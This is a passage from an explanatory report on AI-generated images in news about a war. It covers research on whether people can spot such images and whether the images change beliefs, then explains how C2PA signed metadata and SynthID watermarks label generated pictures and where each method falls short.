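### Whether people can tell, and whether it matters

Dufour and colleagues cite an early survey of more than a hundred Facebook pages that posted AI images, where the comments indicated that many users took the images for real. One such image was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

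A more recent study examined people who were looking for signs of AI. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) analyzes r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether posts are real or generated. The researchers scored how strongly the comments leaned towards "AI", with 50% as the dividing line, and compared the scores with known answers. Generated posts averaged 73.7% and real ones 37.4%, so the group leaned the right way on average.

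But the group's judgement of real posts was getting worse. In November 2025, February 2026 and March 2026, real posts had monthly averages of 46% to 51%, close to or above the dividing line. The odds that the group would mistake a real post for a generated one grew by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on generated posts improved at a similar rate, although that trend could more easily be due to chance. The members seem to have become more suspicious of all posts without getting better at telling real posts from generated ones.

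These are collective verdicts by people who have chosen to look closely. Someone scrolling through war news spends a second or two on each picture and has no group to consult, so everyday accuracy is probably lower. Growing suspicion also does harm where most pictures are real, because it makes it easier for liars to dismiss real pictures as fake (the "liar's dividend").

The Brennan Center's tests showed that asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to verify images. In March, Grok's answers to users misidentified real footage of a destroyed school in Minab, Iran, as coming from Pakistan or Afghanistan, according to EDMO.

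There is less evidence about whether such images change beliefs. Dufour and colleagues cite research showing that a picture can change how accurate people think a claim is, and that deepfakes can alter memories of events. Simon, Altay and Mercier point to research on political advertising, which generally has small effects because persuasion is difficult. Both may be right, since a picture might easily convince someone that a building burned down without changing how they vote.

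Engagement is easier to measure, but people also share pictures they find funny or outrageous. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that researchers who monitored the Dutch election of October 2025 found relatively little AI content, but that the most successful deepfake posts got 23 times as much engagement as ordinary political posts. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle concluded that simple edits of real footage misled the public as effectively as AI did in 2025, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025).

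A good experiment must compare a generated picture with the alternatives. One group could see a false claim with a generated picture, another the same claim with an old photo, and a third the claim alone. If the first two groups believed the claim equally often, realism would matter little, and any added harm would come from volume and speed.

### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

When a filter fails, or the maker's policy allows a misleading picture, a label can still help viewers learn where the picture came from. OpenAI attaches two kinds of label to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 and acknowledges that no single method is enough.

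The first is C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata, which is information stored in the image file alongside the picture. It works in three steps:

1. The company's software writes a record of how the picture was made, including a hash of the image data.
2. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds. A certificate links the company's name to a matching public key.
3. A viewer's software uses the public key to check the signature, then calculates the hash again. If someone has altered either the record or the picture, the check fails.

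Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries a history of changes.

A signed record is strong evidence while it stays attached to the file, but it is easily lost in ordinary use. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites and messaging apps discard metadata when they compress an upload. A valid signature confirms only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so the caption can still be false.

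The second is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that puts the signal in the picture itself. One neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another detects the pattern. The developers train the two together and show the detector altered copies, so that it still works after common changes such as compression or a colour filter. A screenshot therefore usually keeps the watermark, though it loses the C2PA record.

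The signal weakens as the picture loses detail, so severe compression, shrinking or extensive editing can leave too little for the detector to recognize. The detector may also label some real photos as AI-generated. That mistake would be especially harmful during a war, because it would give people an apparently scientific reason to dismiss real evidence.

A missing label doesn't show that a picture is real, because neither method covers every open-weight model. The software around a generator usually adds the label, and whoever runs a downloaded copy controls that software. The maker also can't include its secret signing key in the download, because anyone could then sign pictures in its name. A maker can instead train a model to watermark its pictures, but later fine-tuning may weaken the watermark, and copies downloaded before that training won't have it.

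Labels also do little about old photos with false captions. Suppose half of AI fakes come from generators that add a watermark, and the watermark survives in 80% of those. A detector would then identify 40% of the AI fakes. In March, when AI appeared in 20% of EDMO's fact-checks, that would have been only 8% of the false items in those fact-checks.

The main advantage of watermarks is speed, because a platform can check for one when someone uploads a picture, before anyone else sees it, whereas a Community Note usually arrives after most of the engagement. Signed metadata can also help with real photos, since some cameras now sign each picture as they take it. If the metadata includes the date and survives the upload, a viewer can see that a photo supposedly taken in Tehran this morning is three years old.
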